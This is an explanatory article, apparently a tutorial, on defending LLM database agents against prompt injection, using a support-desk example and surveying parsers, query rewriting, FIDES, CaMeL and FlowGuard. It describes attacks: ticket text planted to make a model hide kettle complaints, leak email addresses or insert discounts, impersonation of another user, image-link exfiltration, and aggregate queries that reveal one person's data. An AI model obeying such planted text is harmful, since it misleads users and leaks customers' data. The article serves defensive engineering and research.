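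A list of forbidden words misses anything its author overlooked. A better check parses the statement into a syntax tree and rejects it if any part isn't on a list of permitted parts. For the support desk, the list might allow one SELECT statement, the three tables, joins, comparisons, grouping, and functions such as count and avg. The check would then reject a statement that saves results to a file, even if the developer had never heard of that feature.

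The parser has to follow the same grammar as the database. MySQL, for instance, executes the contents of specially marked comments, which a parser built for another database would skip.

Functions need their own list because a reading statement can call one that writes. The company might have a function that staff use to grant discounts:

```sql
SELECT grant_discount(318, 20);
```

A SELECT statement can call a function that inserts a row into the discounts table and returns the row's number. In PostgreSQL, a function can run with its creator's privileges, and by default every account may call a new function. A read-only account could therefore grant a discount, and a parser that checked only for SELECT would allow the query.

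The administrator can revoke permission to call a function that changes data, or the software can run each statement in a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL blocks changes to ordinary tables even from inside a function. But if the software sends several commands to the database in one string, the first can end the transaction and the second can write. A parser that accepts only one statement prevents this, so these controls are worth combining even though each looks redundant beside the others.

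### Limiting a customer to their own rows

Rewriting changes a statement instead of refusing it. It suits an assistant whose users should each see only their own data, so assume the company also puts one on its website for customers. Customer 204 logs in and talks the model into this:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
```

Before it reaches the database, the software replaces the table with a subquery:

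```sql
SELECT name, email
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 204) AS customers;
```

The result is the customer's own name and address. The customer's number, 204, comes from the website's login, so telling the chatbot they are someone else doesn't change the result. The same claim had defeated a rule in the prompt. Pedro and colleagues told their chatbot to return only the current user's data and gave it that user's number, but when an attacker said they were now user 2, the chatbot gave them user 2's email address.

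LangShield gets its list of sensitive tables, and the condition for each, from a configuration file. It has to replace every occurrence of those tables in a query, including those in subqueries. It can't detect when a view or function reads the customers table, so the developer must block such views and functions separately.

PostgreSQL's optimiser may merge the inner and outer queries and test the outer query's conditions on rows that the inner one would have removed, although Pedro and colleagues write that the database executes the inner query first. If a test causes an error, the error message may contain a value from another customer's row. PostgreSQL takes precautions against this for row-level security but not for ordinary subqueries, which is one reason to prefer row-level security where the developer can use it.

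On the customer website, restricting rows also keeps most planted text out of the prompt, because the model reads only customer 204's tickets and perhaps the staff's replies, not other customers' tickets. This doesn't protect the manager's assistant, which has to read other people's messages.

### What LangShield stopped

LangShield took 0.7 ms on average to check a statement and 1.87 ms to rewrite it, using a parser written in Python on a desktop computer. The total of about 2.6 ms is too short to justify leaving out either control, and even the faster version of the package's guard model took roughly a second per result.

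Pedro and colleagues report which of their seven attacks each control stopped:

| Attack | Checking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| User asks to delete a table | stopped | not stopped |
| User asks to change records | stopped | not stopped |
| User asks for a whole table | not stopped | stopped |
| User gets around a prompt rule against writing | stopped | not stopped |
| User gets around a prompt rule against reading others' data | not stopped | stopped |
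| Planted text falsifies the answer | not stopped | not stopped |
| Planted text causes additional statements, including a write | stopped | not stopped |

LangShield stopped the attempt in the last row only because the attack needed an UPDATE statement to replace someone's email address. The planted line in the Leeds ticket could start with a SELECT of every address, which the check would allow. Rewriting the query would block that SELECT when the user is a customer, but not when the user is a manager who is allowed to see all customers.

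LangShield can also limit what the model reads by loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand, so that the model may not need to query the database. Pedro and colleagues credit this with stopping the same two attacks as query rewriting. But in their design the model still queries the database whenever it judges the loaded data insufficient, so preloading gives a guarantee only if the developer also removes the database connection. That is feasible for a customer with three tickets, but longer prompts cost more and models limit prompt length.

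### Queries that a developer wrote

First in Pedro and colleagues' list of recommendations is to avoid letting the model write SQL, and to use parameterised queries or other fixed interfaces instead. For the support desk, a developer might store this one under the name complaints_by_city:

```sql
SELECT tickets.opened_on, tickets.message
FROM tickets
JOIN customers ON customers.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
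WHERE customers.city = $1
  AND tickets.category = 'complaint'
  AND tickets.opened_on >= $2
  AND tickets.opened_on < $3;
```

The model outputs only the query's name, a city and two dates. The software checks that the name is on its list and that the dates are valid, and the database treats all three values as data. A planted line can't add the email column, remove the category filter or call a function, because the model's output format has no way to express those changes. For the customer website, the software can fill in the customer's number itself instead of taking it from the model.

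Even if the model can only choose from a list of queries, planted text can still influence which query it picks and what values it supplies. If one of the queries returns a customer's email address, planted text could get the model to call it once for each customer. A developer therefore has to judge the list as a whole, including what someone could do by running its queries repeatedly.

Prewritten queries make most sense where mistakes would be harmful or requests are repetitive, as with discounts and the customer website. The manager's question about why complaints rose in Leeds would soon require queries that nobody had written in advance. An assistant could reasonably let the model write its own SELECT statements under a database account with narrow permissions, and use prewritten queries for every change to the data.

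### Limits on time, rows and cost

A statement that needs only granted privileges can still make the database unresponsive. The join that froze the LAMBDA agent involved two tables of 13.8 million rows each, or about $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ pairs. At 100 million pairs per second, the database would need 22 days to process them. A limit on returned rows doesn't prevent this, since the query might return only a single count.

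A limit on running time holds whatever the model was told, provided that the software can cancel the query. Wang and colleagues found that LAMBDA couldn't cancel a query once it had started, because its database engine ran in the same process as the agent's Python code and the agent had to wait for the query to finish. Eight of the 25 cases for this technique exceeded the test's 30-minute limit, and successful attacks took on average 46.2 times as long as a harmless request. PostgreSQL can cancel a statement after a set number of seconds, but a session can change its own limit, so the parser has to reject statements that change it.

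Databases can also estimate how much work a query will take before running it, and the software can refuse any query above a threshold. The estimates depend on how values are distributed and can be badly wrong for unusual data, including data that an attacker has planted to slow down a join. The time limit is still necessary for those cases.

Agents also need a limit that covers all their statements together. In one attack described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker asks an agent to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and confirm that the results match. For 37 defects in 1,000 items, SQL returns 0 because integer division drops the fraction, while Python returns 0.037. The agent treats the difference as an error and keeps recalculating. Each statement takes almost no time, so only a limit on the number of statements, or on total time and tokens, will end the loop.

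Row limits mainly reduce how much data leaks. LangChain's template includes an instruction to limit results, which a misled model can ignore, but the software can stop reading after 200 rows. An agent could still fetch the next 200 with another statement, but a maximum of ten statements per request would limit it to 2,000 rows before someone had to ask another question.

### When permitted totals reveal one person

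The attack that revealed customer 318's 20% discount from two permitted averages also works with totals. In Wang and colleagues' version, only one taxpayer lives in the North region, so an attacker can find that person's tax by subtracting the total for all other regions from the total for all regions. Neither query violates a privilege, a row policy or a rule that allows only totals.

When the attacker chose the queries, this kind of attack succeeded in none of 25 cases on Databricks and 3 of 25 on BigQuery. Inside DB-GPT, it succeeded in 11 cases with DeepSeek V3.2 and in 4 to 8 with the other three models. In a second technique, the attacker states only a goal, and the agent divides it into permitted queries and combines the answers. This succeeded in 1 case on Databricks, 3 on BigQuery and 10 with DeepSeek V3.2.

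An obvious defence is to refuse totals for small groups. It fails here because both groups can be large while differing by one person. Refusing pairs of groups that differ by only one person fails as well. Say that three totals of two discounts each are

$$x_1 + x_2 = 30, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 25, \qquad x_1 + x_3 = 35.$$

Every pair of groups differs by two people, yet

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 + 35 - 25) = 20.$$

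A user can also get around a minimum group size by adding the same ten customers to each group and asking separately for the total of those ten. A set of totals reveals one person's value if and only if some combination of them cancels out everyone else's values. Software can check for this if it records every total a user receives. But the check misses anything the user learned elsewhere, and two employees can get around it by pooling their answers.

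Another defence adds random noise. If each total carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two totals has noise of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Someone who asks for both totals $n$ times and averages the answers reduces this to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

so 100 repetitions make the estimate ten times as precise. Noise therefore needs a limit on the number of queries. Differential privacy, a formal method for publishing statistics, sets the noise and the limit together, so that the answers barely depend on any one person's data. Wang and colleagues name it, along with query limits and minimum group sizes, among the protections whose absence their attacks exploit. These methods suit assistants that report statistics. They can't help when the manager asks to read last week's complaints, because the correct answer consists of individual records.

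### What vendors offer

Some products for agents now offer these controls as settings, including three for Supabase's MCP server. Read-only mode blocks writes, project-scoped mode confines the agent to one project, and feature groups let the developer remove tools the agent doesn't need. Supabase also advises logging and monitoring every query through the server. It says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode, because a misled model can still reveal whatever the connection can read.

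Its plans from September 2025 would tie access more closely to identity. They include access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, a production mode that restricts riskier behaviour, and a version of the server that uses a project's existing permissions and row-level policies. That server version would address the weakness in the demonstration, where the policies existed but didn't apply to the agent's account.

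The large analytics platforms already connect their agents to their permission systems. Wang and colleagues tested Databricks in a workspace where Unity Catalog, the company's permission system, controls data access, and they tested BigQuery under Google Cloud's access roles. False documents misled both agents despite these default controls. Permissions determine which documents an agent may read, and the agents had permission to read the false ones.

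### A permitted statement that nobody wanted

Put all the suitable controls on the manager's assistant. It logs in as the manager, sees only Leeds, can't read email addresses, and may run one short SELECT statement at a time with approved functions. A planted line in a ticket then persuades the model to add one condition:

```sql
  AND tickets.message NOT LIKE '%kettle%'
```

The statement uses permitted tables and columns, returns fewer rows than before and finishes quickly, so every control allows it. Only a comparison with the manager's request could show that the condition doesn't belong there. If the model instead writes the correct statement but omits the kettles from its answer, the error is in the answer's wording, which database controls don't examine. This is why neither checking nor rewriting stopped the false answer in LangShield's tests.

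Controls on changes to data have the same limit. A constraint on the discounts table can make the database reject any discount above 30%, whichever program sends it, but it can't check what customer 318 was promised.

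## Can the design keep untrusted text away from the step that writes the query?

No database control blocked the condition that hid the kettle complaints. It entered the statement because the model had read a customer's ticket before it finished writing the SQL. A developer can change the order of the steps, or split the work between two models, so that the model that writes the SQL never reads a ticket.

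*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The designs limit what a model can do if untrusted text misleads it.

### Fixing every statement before reading a record

The simplest suitable design for the Leeds request is called plan-then-execute:

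1. The model receives the manager's request and the trusted schema, and nothing else.
2. It writes every statement that the request needs (here only one) and says what should happen to the result.
3. The software locks this plan.
4. The database runs the statement, and the software carries out the rest of the plan.

With $n$ statements in the plan,

$$(s_1, \dots, s_n) = f(q, m).$$

The untrusted text $u$ doesn't appear, so the separation requirement holds for every statement. This assumes that the schema can be trusted and that the request contains only the manager's own words. If the manager pastes a customer's email into the question box, the model reads it while planning.

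Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies include an SQL agent that also writes Python code to analyse results and draw charts. Without protection, it keeps revising its queries and code until it judges the answer good enough. In the protected version, the model writes the code in advance and the code processes the rows, so no language model reads anything from the database. The manager could get a chart of complaints per day or a table of the messages, but not a written summary of them.

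The case study describes what the design loses but doesn't measure it. A single query with a chart works as well as before, but the agent can no longer tell whether the data answers the question. If the city column says "LEEDS" and the query uses different capitalization, the manager gets an empty chart. A developer could let a model look at the result and decide whether to try again, but an instruction planted in the data could then mislead that model. The generated Python also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the necessary connections, because a malicious request could still lead to harmful code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it impractical to ask the user to approve every data transfer, since the number of approvals grows with every query and revision.

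### A planner and a reader

The manager wanted a summary, so some model has to read the tickets. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model, the planner, has tools but never reads records. A second model, the reader, reads them without access to any tools. Ordinary software stores each result under a name and gives the planner only the name.

The planner can write its plan as a short program:

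```python
cities   = query("SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers")
spelling = reader("Which value means Leeds?", cities, answer=one_of(cities))
rows     = query(statement, spelling, "2026-09-28", "2026-10-05")
summary  = reader("Summarise these complaints", rows, answer=text)
show(manager, summary)
```

Here `statement` is a parameterised query that the planner wrote for this request, with placeholders for the city and the two dates. The planner finishes the program before any of it runs, so it never receives the database's spelling of the city, "LEEDS". The query still works because the software passes that spelling to the database as a value.

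The planted line about email addresses reaches only the second call to the reader, and, as in a plain SQL chain, the software never runs what the reader writes. The guarantee covers the structure of the queries but not their values. A customer who entered misleading text as their city might get the reader to choose "York", and the manager would then see the wrong city's complaints.

The reader in this program processes all the tickets together, so one planted line can distort the whole summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version with a separate reader for each document. Each reader would get one ticket and return one answer from a fixed list, such as "late delivery" or "faulty product", and ordinary code would count the answers. A customer who plants an instruction to ignore kettles then affects only their own ticket, which they could also have done by sending a different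 complaint.

### Numbers, dates and listed categories

A planner that gets no information from the data can't investigate why complaints from Leeds rose. If the tickets are about kettles, for example, the planner needs that information before it can search for kettles elsewhere.

The planner can learn this safely if the company has a trusted list of its products. A separate reader picks one product from the list for each ticket, code counts the picks, and the planner receives "kettle: 23". The planner can then write an SQL statement about kettles in every city. This statement depends on untrusted text, so the design doesn't meet the strict separation requirement. But the text can influence the statement only through the counts, because customers can't add sentences to what the planner reads.

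The software has to enforce the format, because a misled reader may ignore a request to answer in one word. FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only tokens that fit the required format. A choice from a list of $k$ entries carries at most

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

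of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from 256 products carries eight, about as much as a single character of text. FIDES records the format along with the value. Its policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text and reject free text from the same source.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be exploited. If the planner checks whether a ticket mentions a promised discount and grants the discount when the answer is yes, a dishonest customer can get it just by mentioning one. Limiting answers to a fixed list also hides any cause that isn't on the list. If the Leeds complaints were about a rude delivery driver, a reader that can only return product names would return something useless.

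### Tracking where each value came from

Hiding all untrusted text from the planner is stricter than many tasks require. Another approach is to let values move through the system with labels attached and check the labels before each action. This is information-flow control. In FIDES, an integrity label says whether a value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If the system derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

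$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

For integrity, the combination is untrusted if either part is. For confidentiality, only people who may read both parts may read the result.

In the Leeds attack, a misled agent selects all customers' email addresses and copies them into a ticket that customer 204 can read on the website. Suppose the addresses have the label {manager, support staff}. Customer 204 can read the ticket but isn't on that list, so the policy blocks the INSERT even if nothing has flagged the planted line as an attack.

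Another FIDES policy permits consequential actions only if trusted information led to them. To keep the planner's context trusted, the software stores untrusted results in variables, as in the two-model design, and the planner can question a separate reader about them. Unlike the planner in the earlier program, the FIDES planner may also read a variable's contents itself. After it does, the planner's context counts as untrusted, and the software refuses consequential actions.

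This protects a SELECT query only if the developer classes SELECT statements as consequential. Otherwise, a planner that has opened the tickets can still drop the Leeds filter or read every email address, though it can't send the addresses to customer 204. But classing them as consequential stops the planner from querying again after it opens a ticket, so the agent loses much of its usefulness.

CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, is less flexible. Its planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, much like the one above, and cannot change it after seeing results. According to *SPA* (2026), every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. In a simplified example from Xiang and colleagues, the agent may create a calendar event only if all attendees are trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL*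 (2025) criticises the choice of Python, whose dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to analyse a program's information flows before it runs.

Both systems depend on correct initial labels, so neither will stop an instruction in a supplier's comments if the company has marked those comments as trusted. Both also assume that the user and the tools aren't malicious. FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place. If an agent sends customer 204 a standard reply only when some secret fact is true, the customer can infer the fact from receiving the reply. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent has read something confidential.

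Labels also spread. If one untrusted ticket goes into a prompt, a cautious system marks everything the model then writes as untrusted, even parts unrelated to the ticket. *Sightline* (2026) reduces this by estimating which inputs affected an output and keeping only their labels. In its test on AgentDojo, a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls. But the method kept the right labels for almost all the attacks, not every one, and a system that estimates labels can't offer quite the same guarantee as one that always keeps them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to separate agents reduces the loss of usefulness. At the support desk, one agent would summarise tickets and another would grant discounts.

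### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the loss vary widely, partly because researchers compare different things. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. In the original FIDES tests, no attack succeeded with suitable policies. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. With enforcement switched off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the ordinary agent because of its extra machinery.

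FIDES did less well in a more recent evaluation. *APPA* (2026) tested two configurations of it on tool-using agents and measured the share of tasks completed without a successful attack. In the harder of two test conditions, one configuration scored 35.8% to 45.0%, depending on the model. APPA's own system scored 69.2% to 76.7%, mainly because it suggests an alternative to the agent after blocking an action. On one benchmark, removing these suggestions cut the system's usefulness to 35.0%, with still no successful attacks. The results cover only those two configurations, not every policy FIDES could enforce.

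Kolluri and colleagues measure how many human approvals an agent needs. They object to the usual comparison with an undefended agent, which completes more tasks because nobody stops it, since a careful company would make a person approve its consequential actions. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid forbidden steps. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and, when no approvals were allowed, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

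A second model also costs money. In the browser tasks of *SPIDES* (2026), which uses a separate reader, each run cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. Roughly doubling the cost is probably acceptable for a weekly question about complaints.

None of these tests used a text-to-SQL benchmark. Database agents revise their queries more often than the agents in AgentDojo revise their plans, so a fixed plan would probably hurt their performance more. Xiang and colleagues note that even a missing software package can make a fixed plan fail. But many ordinary questions need only one SQL statement, and a fixed plan hardly affects performance on those.

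### A rule inside the database

All of these designs rely on software around the model. Summers, Mohammed and Wu propose enforcing the boundary in the database instead, so that it would apply to any agent that connects. The agent could write any query, but the database would withhold results that came from untrusted records. They call the general approach data-flow control. Besides controlling which data an account may read, as privileges do, its rules control how data may be combined to produce a result.

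For prompt injection, Summers and colleagues state the rule informally as "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt". For a query $Q$ on a database $D$, let $v \leadsto o$ mean that the value $v$ contributes to the result row $o$. Then

$$\forall o \in Q(D),\ \forall v \in D:\quad (v \leadsto o) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Unsanitized}(v).$$

No value that contributes to any result row may be unsanitised.

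To apply this, the database has to know which rows contributed to a result. Suppose customer 204 sent two complaints last week, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $c$ is the customer's own row. The origin of a count of these complaints is

$$t_1 \times c + t_2 \times c,$$

where $\times$ stands for a join and $+$ for combining rows into one total. The database might instead count the tickets first and join afterwards, which gives $(t_1 + t_2) \times c$. A rule must not depend on that choice, so Summers and colleagues always multiply out the brackets before applying it.

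FlowGuard, their policy language, expresses the rule through an extra column, "sanitized", in every table. It is false for anything that a user or an agent writes, and becomes true only after some check. The policy for the tickets table is:

```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function bool_and returns true only if the column is true for every row that contributed to a result row. Otherwise, the database drops that result row. Each table needs its own copy of the policy.

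Recording the origin of every result would be slow, so FlowGuard rewrites the query to include the check. If the agent asks for the number of complaints from Leeds, the rewritten statement would look roughly like this (without the dates):

```sql
SELECT complaints
FROM (SELECT count(*) AS complaints,
             bool_and(tickets.sanitized) AS clean
      FROM tickets
      JOIN customers ON customers.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
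      WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
        AND tickets.category = 'complaint') AS checked
WHERE clean;
```

The model never gets a chance to remove the last line, because the software adds it afterwards.

The paper's experiment measured only speed. It ran queries from TPC-H, a standard set of business questions for timing databases, with a policy that dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows. FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries. The experiment didn't include a language model, an attack or the policy about sanitised data, so it didn't test resistance to prompt injection.

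*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) develops the idea further and times it on five database systems, again with almost no average slowdown. One TPC-H query was noticeably slower because the rewriting turns a simple check that a row exists into a full join. The method covers only queries in which adding data can't remove a result. It doesn't cover a question about Leeds customers who have never complained, because a new complaint would remove a customer from the list. Summers and Wu too discuss using the system against prompt injection without testing that use.

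### The policy at the support desk

Customers write the tickets, so all of them start as unsanitised. Say that 50 complaints arrived from Leeds last week:

| State of the 50 tickets | Request for the messages | Request for the number of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| none sanitised | no rows | no row |
| 49 sanitised | 49 messages | no row |
| all sanitised | 50 messages | 50 |

With no sanitised tickets, the assistant has nothing to summarise for the manager. It may well report that nobody in Leeds complained, because the database leaves out the rows without an error message. FlowGuard can also cancel the whole query with an error, which would be better here.

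The count is harmless, because a number can't carry an instruction, yet the policy blocks it too. A single new ticket is enough to block the total, so any customer could disable the weekly statistics by complaining. (The formal rule speaks of values, and the count never uses the message column. But the policy marks whole rows, so the message makes the ticket's date and category unsanitised as well.)

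Summers and colleagues call this policy conservative and simple, and a developer could write a better one. It would help to split the tickets table in two, with each ticket's number, customer, date and category in one table and its message in the other. The database can check that dates are valid and that categories are on the list, so the company could reasonably mark the first table as sanitised. Counts would then work, and the policy would withhold only the messages. The manager's question would still need those messages, because it asks what customers said.

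Someone therefore has to mark messages as sanitised, with only weak evidence for deciding which ones qualify. Summers and colleagues suggest having a user validate the text or checking it for patterns. No pattern separates "please cancel my order", which a customer means for the staff, from an instruction meant for the assistant. If a guard model marks the messages, "sanitised" means only that the model found nothing suspicious, and the database enforces its rules using that label even when it is wrong. An employee could read every ticket first, but that would remove most of the reason for having the assistant summarise them.

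Whoever decides, the assistant's own account must not be able to change the column that holds the mark, or a planted line could get the assistant to approve the ticket that contains it. Any edit to a message must reset the mark, and the mark must follow the text into other tables. Summers and colleagues leave open how to enforce a rule over a series of queries, where unsanitised text may pass through several intermediate results before it reaches a prompt.

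Before its planner opens untrusted data, Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse that data as trusted, which is a more practical time for the decision. For a to-do list with ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of giving ten approvals. This suits cases where the user knows where the text came from and can read it quickly, which may be true of one ticket but is rarely true of 50.

### What happened when data-flow control met an attack

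*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data-flow control to general agents and tests it against prompt injection. The software stores the agent's requests, tool calls and results as database tables. It treats each new tool call as a row to be inserted and checks where the row's values came from. In one task, a user wants to buy a shirt again, but an advertisement in an email contains an instruction for the agent to buy diet pills. The policy requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the software blocks the pill purchase.

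The tests used AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3 235B. The agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. Of nine other defences, six (including CaMeL) let few attacks succeed, but the agent also completed few tasks. The other three let the agent complete many tasks but stopped few attacks.

Most of the gain in usefulness came from telling the agent what it had done wrong. Compared with no defence, task success fell by 36.2% when the software ended the task at the first violation and by 10.5% when it gave only a general warning. Task success rose by 6.5% when the software explained the broken rule and listed the records the agent could use.

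The 0% is weaker evidence for the database rule than it looks. In AgentDyn, the same document often contains both the attack and information that the task needs, so no rule based on the text's origin can separate them. In these cases, the policy has a language model check whether the text contains instructions for the agent. This check has the same weaknesses as other guards, and the researchers tried only one fixed style of attack. A language model also wrote most of the policies, from examples that the researchers had checked. On AgentDojo, some of these policies were so strict that the agent using Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks than it did without them.

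A Leeds ticket also mixes a useful complaint with a planted instruction. The system can check the shirt against the order history, but no second source records what the customer complained about.

### Is the lost flexibility worth it?

FlowGuard was partly a response to Summers and colleagues' objection that existing design patterns confine an agent to prewritten queries. Summers and Wu add that such defences block safe actions because they don't track how data moves.

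The objection about prewritten queries fits only one of the patterns well, the one in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions. In the SQL-agent case, the model writes a new query for each request, so developers don't have to predict the queries. The model can't write another query after reading the result, but that is a much smaller loss than being limited to prewritten queries.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss openly. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful agents people can build today. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, welcomed the paper and quoted its claim that the patterns offer a valuable trade-off. (He invented one of them, so his approval isn't surprising.)

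FlowGuard still faces the trade-off. It lets the agent write any query but, in its simple form, returns nothing about complaints, and a policy that forbids a count also forbids a safe action. *Environment Steering* restores the usefulness, but partly by letting a language model judge untrusted text. A two-model design with typed answers seems better for the manager's questions because it allows a count, a summary and some investigation without anyone certifying the tickets. Data-flow control looks more useful for controlling what an agent writes to the database, where the company often has a trustworthy source.

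### Why the answer can still mislead

In the two-model program, nothing in a ticket can change the structure of the SQL statements, but a planted line can still distort the summary written by the model that reads the tickets. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential in their basic design, so FIDES checks tool calls but not answers. They note that a developer can check answers too. But everything derived from a ticket is untrusted, so a strict check would block every summary of tickets, including undistorted ones.

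An answer can leak data as well as misinform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a chat window may load images from web addresses in the model's output. A misled reader could put other customers' complaints into such an address, and the manager's browser would send them to the attacker when it displayed the summary. This could happen even though the reader has no tools, so the software should remove links and images from anything a reader writes.

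If a separate reader chooses a category for each ticket, an instruction planted in one ticket can affect only that ticket's category. The manager then gets a table of counts, which is harder to distort but less informative.

### Which requests survive

The table assumes that nobody has sanitised any tickets and that FIDES treats only changes to data as consequential.

| Request | Fixed plan, no model reads records | Planner and reader, typed answers | FIDES, planner may open tickets | FlowGuard's simple policy |
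|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many complaints came from Leeds? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What did customers complain about? | shows the messages, no summary | yes, but a planted line can distort a free-text summary | yes, with the same weakness | no |
| Why did complaints rise, and is it the same elsewhere? | only comparisons planned in advance | yes, if the cause is on a list | yes, but tickets can influence later queries | no |
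| Give the customer in ticket 4712 what they were promised | no, unless a person enters the amount | yes, if the policy accepts a number from the ticket | only with approval or endorsement | no |

For ticket 4712, the planner could write the parameterised INSERT statement described earlier. The software would take the customer's number from the ticket's row, and a reader would supply only a percentage between 1 and 30 and a date. Customer 318 could still exaggerate the promise. By default, FIDES would refuse the INSERT because the percentage is untrusted. Endorsing the ticket would make FIDES allow the INSERT without confirming the promise.

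Data-flow control suggests a better solution, provided that the company changes its records. Summers and Wu describe an agent that files business expenses, with a policy under which every expense must come from an existing receipt. The support desk could do the same with a "promises" table that only employees can write to, and in which they record each offer they make on the phone. The policy, in Summers and Wu's notation, would be:

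```
SOURCE REQUIRED promises
SINK discounts
CONSTRAINT promises.customer_id = discounts.customer_id
  AND promises.percent = discounts.percent
  AND promises.expires_on = discounts.expires_on
ON FAIL KILL
```

The database would now reject an INSERT with a percentage copied from the ticket, because that percentage didn't come from a row in the promises table. The agent would have to copy the discount from the employee's record. If that record contained 10%, customer 318 would get 10%, regardless of the percentage in the ticket.
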